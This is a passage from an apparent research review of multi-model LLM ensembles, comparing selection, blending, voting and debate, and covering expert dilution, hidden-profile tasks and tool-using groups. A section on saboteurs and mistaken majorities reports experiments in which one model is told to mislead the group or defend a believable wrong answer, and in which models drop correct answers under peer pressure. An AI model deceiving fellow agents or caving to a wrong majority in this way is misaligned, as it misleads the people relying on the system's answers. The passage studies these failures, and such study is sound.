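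The other gain came from adding a second model after blending 30 Qwen2-7B drafts on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen2-7B, raised accuracy by around 2 points. The coding model, which was about 5 points weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. But adding a model of similar accuracy did not always help. In a separate test with six drafts, an even mix of Qwen and Llama drafts scored 70.7%, better than Qwen's drafts alone (69.0%) but worse than Llama's alone (71.3%).

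### Three ways to finish, on 42 tasks

In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy (2026) argues that mixing models fails in such experiments because blending wastes the best draft. The experiment covered 42 tasks in seven categories, including programming, fiction, ethics, logic and summarisation. The main group had three strong models: Anthropic's Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three smaller models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3) judged the drafts in pairs to choose a winner.

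In the version with a vote, each member voted for one of the drafts, since long texts have no "most frequent answer" to count. In the blending version, Claude Sonnet wrote a new answer from the three drafts. The judges then compared each result with the best output from an Opus-only run, so 50% means parity with that baseline. The last column gives the verdicts of two other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5, that had taken no part in choosing:

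| Members | Final step | Win rate | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Selection | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Three copies of Opus | Selection | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Vote for a draft | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Blending | 17.9% | 31.2% |
| Opus, Gemini, Haiku | Selection | 92.9% | 72.6% |

The original win rates for selection have the same problem as *DeliberationBench*, because the judges that chose the draft also evaluated it. With independent evaluators, the mixed group's lead over parity fell from 31 points to 11, and its lead over blending fell from 63 to 30. The order of the conditions barely changed, so using the same judges for both steps explains much of the size of the effects but probably not their direction.

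The independent evaluators were not ideal either. Gemini 2.0 Flash comes from the same family as one of the members, and it rated 77% of all comparisons as ties. Maryanskyy left out a third evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, because it rated 99.6% of comparisons as ties.

The original judges also disagreed about the value of mixing. Claude Sonnet preferred the mixed group's answer to the baseline 95.8% of the time, GPT-5-mini 75.6% and DeepSeek-V3 59.5%. DeepSeek-V3, the only judge unrelated to any member, gave the copies a slightly higher win rate (61.9%) than the mixed group, although Maryanskyy reports that it shows the same pattern as the other judges. The judges agreed much more closely about blending, with win rates of 23.4%, 13.1% and 34.5% respectively.

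### How much of the gain a selector must capture

Maryanskyy's explanation for these results is a simple model of selection. Let M be the average quality of a group's drafts and O the average quality of the best draft on each question. A selector that captures a share s of the gap between them returns drafts with an average quality of

Q = M + s(O − M).

A random choice has s = 0 and a perfect one s = 1. If μ is the average quality of the strongest single model, the mixed group beats that model when s is greater than

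s* = (μ − M) / (O − M).

Suppose the average draft scores 0.60, the best draft 0.90 and the strongest single model 0.70. The threshold is then 0.10/0.30, so the selector must capture more than one third of the possible gain for mixing to beat using the strongest model alone. A selector that captures 20% of the gain returns drafts that average 0.66, below the strongest model's 0.70, while one that captures 60% returns drafts that average 0.78.

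Landesberg calls the share s recovery. GPT-5's recovery was 21% with separate scores and 61% with side-by-side comparison, so the same judge would clear the threshold only with the side-by-side prompt.

The equation for Q follows directly from the definition of s, so it always holds, although Maryanskyy presents it as a modelling assumption. The model's actual assumptions are that s stays the same when the group changes, that copies offer nothing to select from, and that blending has an s of about zero. The 42-task experiment tests none of these directly, because it measured win rates rather than M, O or s. A pilot with eight tasks put the threshold at 0.57, plus or minus about 0.08.

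### Selecting among copies

The assumption about copies is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In Li and colleagues' experiment, choosing from six WizardLM drafts scored 60.2%, compared with 53.1% for a single WizardLM answer. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports a similar gain in mathematics, where OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then ranked them. Taking the top-ranked proof improved accuracy by 17%.

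Maryanskyy supports the assumption by pointing out that all 756 independent verdicts on the copies were ties, supposedly because the three Opus drafts were indistinguishable. That would be remarkable for poems and short stories sampled with ordinary randomness. GLM-5 called every one of these comparisons a tie, but only about 38% of the others. It is more likely that the evaluators were often comparing a text with itself, since the baseline was also the best output of an Opus-only run.

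If so, the 50% for copies does not show whether selecting among copies beats a single answer. But it would make the mixed group's result more impressive, because that group would have beaten the best of several Opus drafts.

Allowing for selection among copies raises the threshold. If the best of the copies' drafts has an average quality of C, and the selector captures the same share of the gap in both groups, mixing beats copies when s is greater than

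(μ − M) / ((O − M) − (C − μ)).

If C is 0.80 in the example, the threshold rises from one third to 0.10/0.20, or one half. If C is 0.85, it rises to two thirds. If C is 0.90, even a perfect selector gains nothing from mixing.

### When a weaker member helps

The same model gives the effect of adding a member. Quality changes by

s × (change in O) + (1 − s) × (change in M).

Suppose a group of three has an average draft quality, M, of 0.60 and a best-draft quality, O, of 0.90. Adding a member whose drafts average 0.40 lowers M to 0.55. If the new member sometimes writes the best draft and raises O to 0.95, a selector with s = 0.6 gains 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.01. If O rises only to 0.92, the change is 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.05, a loss of 0.008. A weak member that never writes the best draft lowers quality under any imperfect selector.

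The gain of 0.01 is also easily lost, because adding one more draft can make selection harder. In the first case, the gain disappears if s drops from 0.60 to 0.575.

Maryanskyy's most surprising result seems to favour including a weak model in the group. The group with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, cost 60% less than the three strong models and had a win rate of 92.9%, compared with their 81.0%. The suggested reason is that a weak draft makes the best one easier to recognise, which would raise s.

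But Haiku replaced GPT-5.4 in this group, so the experiment did not test adding a member. The swap also meant that two of the three models were from Anthropic, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model used as a judge, chose this group's answer 99.4% of the time. Maryanskyy did not plan the comparison in advance and labels it exploratory. The independent evaluators also favored this group, so the result deserves a proper test, but it is too early to add weak models to groups based on this result.

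OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models and offers blending as a product, directly tested adding a model to a blend. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reports the scores on 100 research tasks that models answered with web search. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from 2026, scored 50.3% and 60.4% alone and 66.0% when Opus blended their answers. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.5% alone, left the score almost unchanged at 65.9%. The effect of adding Gemini ranged from a gain of 2.4 points on academic questions to a loss of 2.7 on general knowledge, but with 100 tasks spread over ten subjects, these differences could easily be chance.

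Blending improved even more on the individual scores of three cheaper models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best of them scored 42.0% alone, and their blend scored 63.8%. This is the strongest result for blending with recent models, but Thomas did not test blending several drafts from one model or selecting one of the same drafts, so the gain can't be attributed to mixing.

### Studies in which blending beat selection

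Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both varied the way of combining drafts, although Maryanskyy writes that neither did. Li and colleagues found that blending scored more than five points higher than the most consistent answer. Wang and colleagues had Qwen1.5-110B either pick one of the six drafts or blend them, and blending did significantly better on AlpacaEval 2.0. That comparison is cleaner than Maryanskyy's in one respect, because the same model did both jobs. In Maryanskyy's experiment, three judges made the selection and one of them wrote the blend, an imbalance similar to that of the unequal selectors in *DeliberationBench*.

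Maryanskyy also used Sonnet, a weaker model from the same family as Opus, to blend the drafts. Selection returned a complete draft by Opus, GPT-5.4 or Gemini, while blending returned a text by Sonnet. Having Opus write the blend, or Sonnet rewrite a single draft, would have shown how much of the loss came from the choice of writer.

The most detailed evidence for blending comes from Khairi, D’souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*. Their five members were Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Command A, a 111B model from Cohere. Command A also wrote the blends, while a model trained to score answers made the selections. GPT-4o judged the results against answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 requests in ten languages:

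| Drafts | Selection | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Five different models | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| The same, with Gemma 3 4B in place of 27B | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Four models, without Kimi K2 | 60.2% | 62.9% |
| Five drafts from DeepSeek-V3 | 58.9% | 59.0% |

Blending beat selection by 4.4 points when five different models wrote the drafts, and tied with it when one model wrote them all. Blending therefore made better use of variety than selection did, which is the opposite of what Maryanskyy's model predicts. The result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because DeepSeek-V3 was not the best member of the group. Replacing one member with a much smaller version did little harm but did not help.

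Khairi and colleagues blended five Command A drafts of each translation. For German, Russian and Chinese, the blends scored higher than the best of the five drafts, chosen using a reference translation, so s in Maryanskyy's terms was above 1. On geography questions, blends of the five models' drafts were correct 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for selection and 48.9% for the best single model.

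However, blending does better than selection only when the model combining the drafts is good enough. When the smallest Gemma 3 models did the combining, selection did better, but blending did better with larger ones. Results on school mathematics were mixed. Khairi and colleagues suggest this may be because such tasks are poorly suited to blending.

In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), blending beat selection by a large margin on open-ended research reports, but the difference was smaller on searches with a definite answer. The paper's explanation is that each draft of a report may contain good parts that the others lack, whereas a search attempt is usually either right or wrong. Results on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 fit this explanation. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), selection by judges solved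 seven more puzzles than a majority vote, and letting the judges blend added only one more.

The most plausible cause of Maryanskyy's result is the weaker blender, but no experiment has isolated its effect. The type of task can't explain the result, because many of the 42 tasks required long, open-ended texts, where blending should have done well, and it lost in every category.

### Blends that copy a draft, and blends that ignore the problem

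Sometimes the blender copies one of the drafts, so blending gives the same result as selection. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave optimisation problems to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a program scored every draft. On five of seven tasks, the blender reproduced the best draft at least 80% of the time. The blender was given the scores, so it could easily identify the best draft. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites similar copying as a reason to train models to select.

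Ann and colleagues also tested every combination of the two factors that Maryanskyy varied only in part. On three tasks, they took drafts from the same model or from different models, then either blended them or chose the one with the highest score. Using different models raised quality by 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blending had almost no effect. But nearly all of the gain from different models came from one task. Without that task, the gain was 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero.

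When a blend is correct although every draft was wrong, it may seem to have combined good steps from flawed attempts. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports this on about 1% of questions. The blender may also have solved the problem again by itself, however. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested this possibility with Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on 60 competition mathematics problems. The model either blended four of its own drafts or made a fresh attempt without seeing them. Accuracy depended on how many of the drafts were correct:

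| Correct drafts | Blending | Fresh attempt | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every draft was wrong, reading them made the model less likely to find the right answer. It wrote about 1,700 tokens when blending drafts and 8,300 when starting from scratch, so it may have relied on the drafts instead of working through the problem. Reading solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, which suggests that the wrong answers were not the only cause.

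Blending had its largest advantage over voting when exactly one draft was correct. In those cases it also did better than a fresh attempt, but not by a statistically significant margin. When two or more drafts were correct, voting did better than blending, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

Which protocol scores higher on a whole test therefore depends on how often each case occurs. If no draft is correct on 30% of questions, exactly one is correct on 20%, and at least two are correct on 50%, these figures give 62% for blending and 51% for a vote. If the proportions are 5%, 5% and 90%, they give 84% for blending and 87% for a vote. Different models should produce exactly one correct draft more often than copies of the same model do, because their errors overlap less. That would favour blending or selection over a vote in mixed groups, but Farmanfarmaian tested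 only drafts from one model.

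## One expert among weaker members: what discussion does to the best answer

A vote usually fails when only one member has the right answer. Discussion might still lead the group to that answer, because the member that found it can explain why the others are wrong. This rarely helped in debates among copies of one model, but copies can add little to one another's answers. Discussion should be more likely to help when one member is much more capable than the rest.

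In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested groups of this kind. Four members first answered alone. They then stated their answers in random order and discussed them for four rounds, with every member speaking in each round. No member had an assigned role. Each member then answered once more, and the group returned the most frequent answer, choosing at random in a tie.

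### A planted expert

Three of the tasks come from research on human teams. In two of them, the group ranks 15 items by their usefulness, after a crash landing on the Moon in one and a fire on a yacht in the other. In the third, the group ranks four candidates for student president. The error is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position. If the correct order is A, B, C and the group answers B, A, C, then A and B are each one place off and the error is 2.

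The members were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, copies of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. Both are small models from 2024. One member in each group received the information behind the correct ranking, which made it the expert. The average errors, over about 30 runs in most conditions, were:

| Task | Random order | Expert alone | Group, expert not named | Group, expert named | Group of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
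| Moon | 74.7 | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 74.7 | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Election | 5.0 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

On both survival tasks, the group's error was about ten points higher than the expert's. In the election task, the information all members share points to the wrong candidate. When nobody knew who the expert was, the group's ranking was worse than a random one.

The last column shows that when all four members had the expert's information, the group did about as well as one expert alone. The loss appeared only when the members' knowledge was unequal, so errors introduced by a long conversation itself can't explain it.

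Some of the loss may still come from the final vote. Two rankings of 15 items rarely match exactly unless the members have agreed on one list. If the four final rankings all differed, the rule picked one at random, and the expert's ranking had a one-in-four chance of being chosen.

### Finding the expert and following the expert

A group can fail to identify its expert, or identify it and still not follow it. To separate the two failures, Pappu and colleagues named the expert in some of the runs and told the other members to adopt its whole ranking, changing it only for clear reasons. The improvement from naming the expert measures the failure to identify it, and the gap that remains between the group's score and the expert's own measures the failure to follow it.

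By this measure, failure to find the expert explains none of the gap on the Moon task, about 12% on the yacht task and 44% on the election task. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is failing to follow the expert. They contrast this with earlier studies in which human teams matched their expert once the teams knew who it was, though Pappu and colleagues tested no human teams themselves.

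Stricter instructions fixed much of the problem. An automatic search for better wording produced a prompt that describes copying the expert's exact ranking as "the safest strategy". On the Moon task, this prompt cut the group's error from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two thirds of the gap to the expert's own 13.6. The group's failure to follow the expert is therefore at least partly due to the prompt. But running a group that copies one member's list costs many times as much as asking that member directly.

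In another version, the researchers divided the expert's information among the four members. The group's error was 30.1 on the Moon task and 30.9 on the yacht task, and it fell by only about one point when the members were told who knew what. The baseline was a single model with all the information, whereas each member had only part of it. This version therefore tests whether members can pool their knowledge, not whether they protect the best answer.

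### The headline gap and the best member

The paper's summary reports that groups lost up to 41.1% relative to their expert on standard tests. These experiments used stronger models, with different members for each test and no planted information. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) of very hard questions written by specialists. The members' scores alone, in per cent, were:

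| Test | Best member | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, 86.5 | o3-mini 80.0, GPT-4o 73.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku 69.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | o4-mini, 78.0 | Claude Opus 4 76.0, Claude Haiku 4.5 61.5, GPT-4o 53.5 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.5, 52.0 | GPT-4o 35.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 33.5, Claude Opus 4 32.5 |
| HLE | GPT-5, 29.0 | Claude Opus 4 15.0, o4-mini 14.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o-mini, 73.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku 59.5, Claude 3 Haiku 37.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo 33.5 |

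Each group answered 100 questions per test:

| Test | Vote | Debate | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | Best member | At-least-one-correct bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83 | 87 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 80 | 76 | 83 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 48 | 51 | 60 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| HLE | 14 | 26 | 28 | 36 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 70 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

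The "expert" in the headline is whichever model happened to answer a given question correctly, so it can change from question to question. The 41.1% ((47.5 − 28) / 47.5) is therefore the relative shortfall on HLE from the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly. By the same measure, GPT-5 alone falls 38.9% short on HLE, and the best member on each of the five tests falls between 5.8% and 38.9% short.

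On four of the tests, the group scored between half a point and two points below its best member. With 100 questions, such differences could easily be chance. They may also be slightly too large, because picking the highest of four measured scores favours a model that was lucky. The exception is MATH-500, where the group scored 10.5 points below its best member. Two of the group's four members solved only about a third of those problems alone.

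*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) gives a clearer case of a group doing worse than its best member. It had models rate 20 submissions and measured the error of their ratings. Groups of three Gemini copies reached a more accurate consensus than groups with one model from each of three families. Discussion did not make the copies more accurate, so several separate answers from Gemini would have done as well.

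Naming the expert raised the group above its best member on four of the five benchmark tests. It also closed 55% of the total gap to the bound, so on these tests failing to identify the expert mattered at least as much as failing to follow it. The survival tasks gave the opposite result.

The researchers used the answer key to decide which model was the expert on each question, so nobody could identify the expert this way in practice. The prompt for SimpleQA also told members that the expert's first answer was "known to be correct". A program with that information could reach the bound by returning the expert's answer without any discussion.

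### Why discussion beat the vote here

Discussion beat the vote on all five tests, with 304 correct answers out of 500 compared with 275. Debate did too, with 311. The usual result with copies is the opposite. The gain from discussion was largest on HLE, where the vote scored 14%, about the same as a typical weaker member. Discussion brought the group within a point of GPT-5 on that test, and the weaker models often ended up with the strongest model's answer, at least there.

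Some of the advantage may come from the rule for ties. Suppose GPT-5 is right on an open-ended question and the other three members each give a different wrong answer. Each answer then has one vote, and a random choice among them is right 25% of the time. A rule that gave these ties to the strongest member would be right every time, without any discussion. Pappu and colleagues did not test such a rule.

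The budgets were also unequal. The vote used four calls per question, while the discussion used at least 24: four first answers, sixteen turns and four final answers. A fair comparison would include a vote over six answers from each member, or over 24 answers from the best member.

### Groups of two, four and eight

According to the paper's summary, the problem grows with group size. The evidence comes from the three ranking tasks, which the two small models did in groups of two, four and eight. The gap between the group's error and the expert's grew with group size on every task, whether or not the group knew who the expert was. The correlations were between 0.32 and 0.59, so size accounted for roughly 10% to 35% of the variation in the gap.

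Pappu and colleagues call this expertise dilution. Simple averaging would produce it. If the expert correctly puts an item in 3rd place and every other member puts it in 9th, the average place is 6 in a group of two, 7.5 in a group of four and 8.25 in a group of eight. The error on that item grows from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, even though no member's ranking has changed.

Each group had exactly one expert, so every added member knew less than the expert. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when new members are as good as existing ones. It also didn't test how group size affects the stronger models, which worked only in groups of four.

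### Compromise and deference

To see how the expert's advantage disappeared, the researchers had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in about 30 conversations per task, all from groups that knew who the expert was. It labeled an ordinary member's turn as deference when the member adopted the expert's ranking because of its expertise, and as compromise when the member proposed a position between the expert's and its own. It labeled the expert's turn as persistence when the expert kept its position, and as flexibility when it gave way. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

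In one Moon conversation, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits regulate temperature. Another member called these points valid, then suggested 8th place as a compromise.

On the Moon and election tasks, gaps were larger in groups that compromised more (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69) and in groups whose expert was more flexible (0.58 and 0.61). Groups with more deference had smaller gaps (−0.44 and −0.68). On the yacht task, no correlation was distinguishable from zero.

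These correlations are weak evidence about causes. The gap measures how much worse the group's list is than the expert's, so a group that adopts the expert's list has no gap almost by definition. The conversations also came from three mixes of models. If one model both compromises more and ranks items worse, compromise and poor rankings will be correlated even if compromise does no harm. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but they did not compare these models with models trained without it.

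*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing groups of models with groups of people. Discussion improved the average member's answer more often than it preserved the best first answer. The models conformed more than the people did, and their groups settled on an answer earlier.

### When a weaker model joins a debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested what happens to correct answers when weaker models take part. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the much weaker Mistral 7B, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Each score averages five samples of 100 questions, with a standard error that was usually between one and three points. These are the results for six of the ten groups, in per cent:

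| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

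Debate lowered the score in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. The rate was similar for groups of copies of one model (6 of 9) and mixed groups (15 of 21), so mixing models is not the main cause.

The effect of a weak member is clearer when it replaces a stronger one. Replacing one of three Llamas with Mistral lowered the vote's score by 5 to 10 points before the debate and by 8 to 14 points after it, depending on the test. Debate thus increased the loss by three or four points. With GPT-4o-mini in place of Llama, the loss after the debate was only 1.4 to 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

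Members changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other member agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues also told the models that they would earn a point for each correct answer and should maximise their total. This did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them.

These results seem to contradict the five benchmark tests, where discussion and debate both beat the vote. Part of the difference may be that the vote here already favoured the best member, which left discussion little to add. In the group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals, the vote scored 90.2% on GSM8K before the debate, although a single Mistral was right only 34.2% of the time. If the vote had picked at random whenever all three disagreed, it could not have scored much above 77%, even if the two Mistrals were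 never right on the same question. GPT-4o-mini's answer must therefore have won most of those disagreements, perhaps because of the tie rule or because the program discarded answers it couldn't read.

A weak member can also lower a group's score through its vote alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran small tests with ten-member groups split evenly between two small models. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed group did worse than a group made only of its better model. On MMLU-Hard, a group of Llamas and Ministrals fell 14.0 points short of the better model's group after debate, and 10.8 points short when the members revised their answers without reading one another's. Most of that loss therefore came from the weaker votes. The evidence is thin, because each test was one run of 100 questions.

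### A stronger member lifts the others, up to its own level

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, separated a member's influence on the other members from its vote. They grouped two copies of one model with a different model, and compared the two copies' accuracy with that of the same model in a group of three copies. Any benefit from trying again is present in both groups, so it cancels out.

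Across nine combinations of models and mathematics tests, the two copies gained an average of 9.6 points after one exchange with a stronger newcomer and 0.5 points after one with a weaker newcomer. This does not contradict Wynn and colleagues, because the weaker newcomers trailed by less than ten points, whereas Mistral trailed Llama by 15 to 42.

Discussion can change many answers even when the net gain is near zero. On MuSiQue, a 7B Qwen model joined two copies of Gemma 3 12B, which were 10.8 points more accurate. When the Gemma copies were wrong and Qwen was right, they adopted its answer 62.5% of the time. But they also abandoned more of their own correct answers, and the net gain was only 1.2 points.

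Nilayam and colleagues summarise the results in a formula:

gain ≈ κ × lead × reception.

The lead is the newcomer's advantage in accuracy, or zero if the newcomer is less accurate. Reception is the probability that a wrong member becomes right when the newcomer starts with the right answer. The constant κ was 1.09. The formula fits the nine combinations almost perfectly, but the researchers acknowledge that part of the fit follows from the definitions.

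A better test used two combinations that had not been used to fit the formula. One paired copies of the 7B Qwen model with Gemma 3 12B, and the other paired them with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. Gemma's lead was 9.1 points and GPT-OSS's was 21.5, while reception was about 60% in both. The formula predicted gains of 6.6 and 15.1 points, and the measured gains were 7.9 and 16.9.

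After four rounds with GPT-OSS-120B, the gain reached 21.4 points, almost the whole lead. The majority did not beat the best score of its most influential member in any of the five settings that allowed the comparison, although other members sometimes had correct answers that this member lacked. In these groups, calling the strongest model alone would have been cheaper and at least as accurate.

### Saboteurs and mistaken majorities

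The tendency that dilutes an expert's advice might also dilute bad advice. Pappu and colleagues tested this on the two survival tasks by giving one member the worst possible ranking and telling it to make the group's result worse. No other member had special information. Error rose only slightly in groups of various sizes.

There were only three runs per condition, and the worst possible ranking is easy to reject because it puts the most useful items last. Sabotage did much more damage in the experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, who gave one member a believable wrong answer to defend. When the saboteur was a stronger model than the others, correct members switched to a wrong answer 10.2 percentage points more often than in a group of copies. When it was weaker, the increase was 0.4 points. In a group of Qwen copies and GPT-OSS-120B, making GPT-OSS-120B a saboteur instead of an honest member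 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points after four rounds, more than the honest version had added. Members evidently give weight to a stronger model's arguments whether it is honest or not.

A majority can mislead a group without any saboteur. Carro and colleagues planted beliefs in panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 copies. When most judges on a panel held the false belief, the vote was right 12.1% of the time both before and after they read the debate. The researchers also sorted human participants into groups of three. Among the 36 groups in which most members started with the false belief, the number with a correct vote rose from 7 to 15.

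The human gain came from reading the debate and is not statistically significant by itself. The people in these groups never talked as a group, because the researchers assembled the groups afterwards from separate answers. In a different condition, where people did discuss the debate, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 acted as judges and discussed the question in panels of three, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time and a judge in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, so the pressure to agree fell almost entirely on the minority.

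Forced consensus lowered accuracy only in panels where most judges had started with the true belief. After reading the debate, 92.6% of these panels had a correct majority, but only 81.9% reached a correct consensus, and no panel improved. Deadlock may explain some of that loss, because about 16 of all 386 panels never agreed and were counted as wrong.

In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority were no more likely to keep their answer when it was right. They abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time, a difference that could be chance. In panels of seven drawn from different models, they abandoned a correct answer less often (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%), and the contrast with the panels of copies was significant. The mixed panels also had varied personas, and all the judges' beliefs came from prompts, so some judges may have kept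 a wrong answer because they were playing a role.

### When each member holds different facts

In all of these experiments except the one that divided the expert's information, one model could in principle have answered alone. Discussion is harder to avoid when each member has facts that the others lack. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and the facts only one person knows reveal the right one. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups talk much more about the shared facts than the private ones, and are less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all have every fact.

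Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 such tasks for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In one, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the trails, which makes North Hill look like the worst choice.

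Each leader has one more fact: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a huge fire has stopped the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill, but no leader can work this out alone.

Three of the tasks were written by hand and five came from studies with people. GPT-4.1 generated the other 57, and the researchers kept only tasks that this model solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one member's share of them. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Average accuracy after discussion was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single model with all the facts.

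Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5 nano did not improve with discussion. On the three handwritten tasks, human groups of four rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, and scored 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap caused by missing facts for people, and about a third for GPT-4.1.

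The instructions made sharing difficult because they left out the fact that members had different information and limited each message to one or two sentences. On the same three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 about the difference raised its score to 36.7%, and telling it to share everything raised the score to 46.7%.

To find out whether the members failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed the rules on 18 tasks. In one version, every member's first message contained all of its facts. In another, the members spent two rounds naming one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence and voted. Accuracy in per cent was:

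| Model | Ordinary discussion | All facts in the first message | Structured exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7 | 92.6 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3 | 98.2 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3 | not tested | 74.3 |

The models could use the facts once they had them, so the problem was that they hadn't shared them. The size of the improvement is less certain. The scores for ordinary discussion are strangely low, given that Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55.0% on the full set of 65 tasks. But the scores with better rules are high even without that comparison, and the structured exchange did not require identifying which facts were missing.

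Adding a dissenter was less reliable. When one of the four members was told to disagree, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

The researchers also report that failures get worse as groups grow. They tested this only with GPT-4.1:

| Members | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
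| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Each group size had its own tasks, with only five for the larger groups, and groups of six did better than groups of five. Larger groups also faced a harder problem because every member held a fact that the group needed, so accuracy would fall even if members of large groups shared just as readily as members of small ones. If each member mentions its fact 80% of the time, all the facts are mentioned 51% of the time in a group of three, 41% in a group of four and 21% in a group of seven.

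The result suggests that a system should collect the facts before its members start to argue. If a program can put all the facts in one prompt, a single model can answer without a discussion. The result does not show that a larger group would do worse on the same question, because in this setting an extra member brings another piece of the problem.

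## Groups of agents that use tools: 260 matched configurations

A language model working as an agent uses a tool, such as a web search or a program, reads the result and decides what to do next, often many times before it answers. Sharing this kind of work among several members of a group causes problems that don't arise when each member answers the same question.

Suppose three members of a group share four wooden planks in Minecraft. One turns two planks into sticks while another is still planning a table that needs all four, so the second member's plan no longer works. To avoid this, members have to report what they have done, but a short message leaves out most of what its author has seen. A wrong message can also spoil every later step that depends on it, and a vote at the end can't repair those steps.

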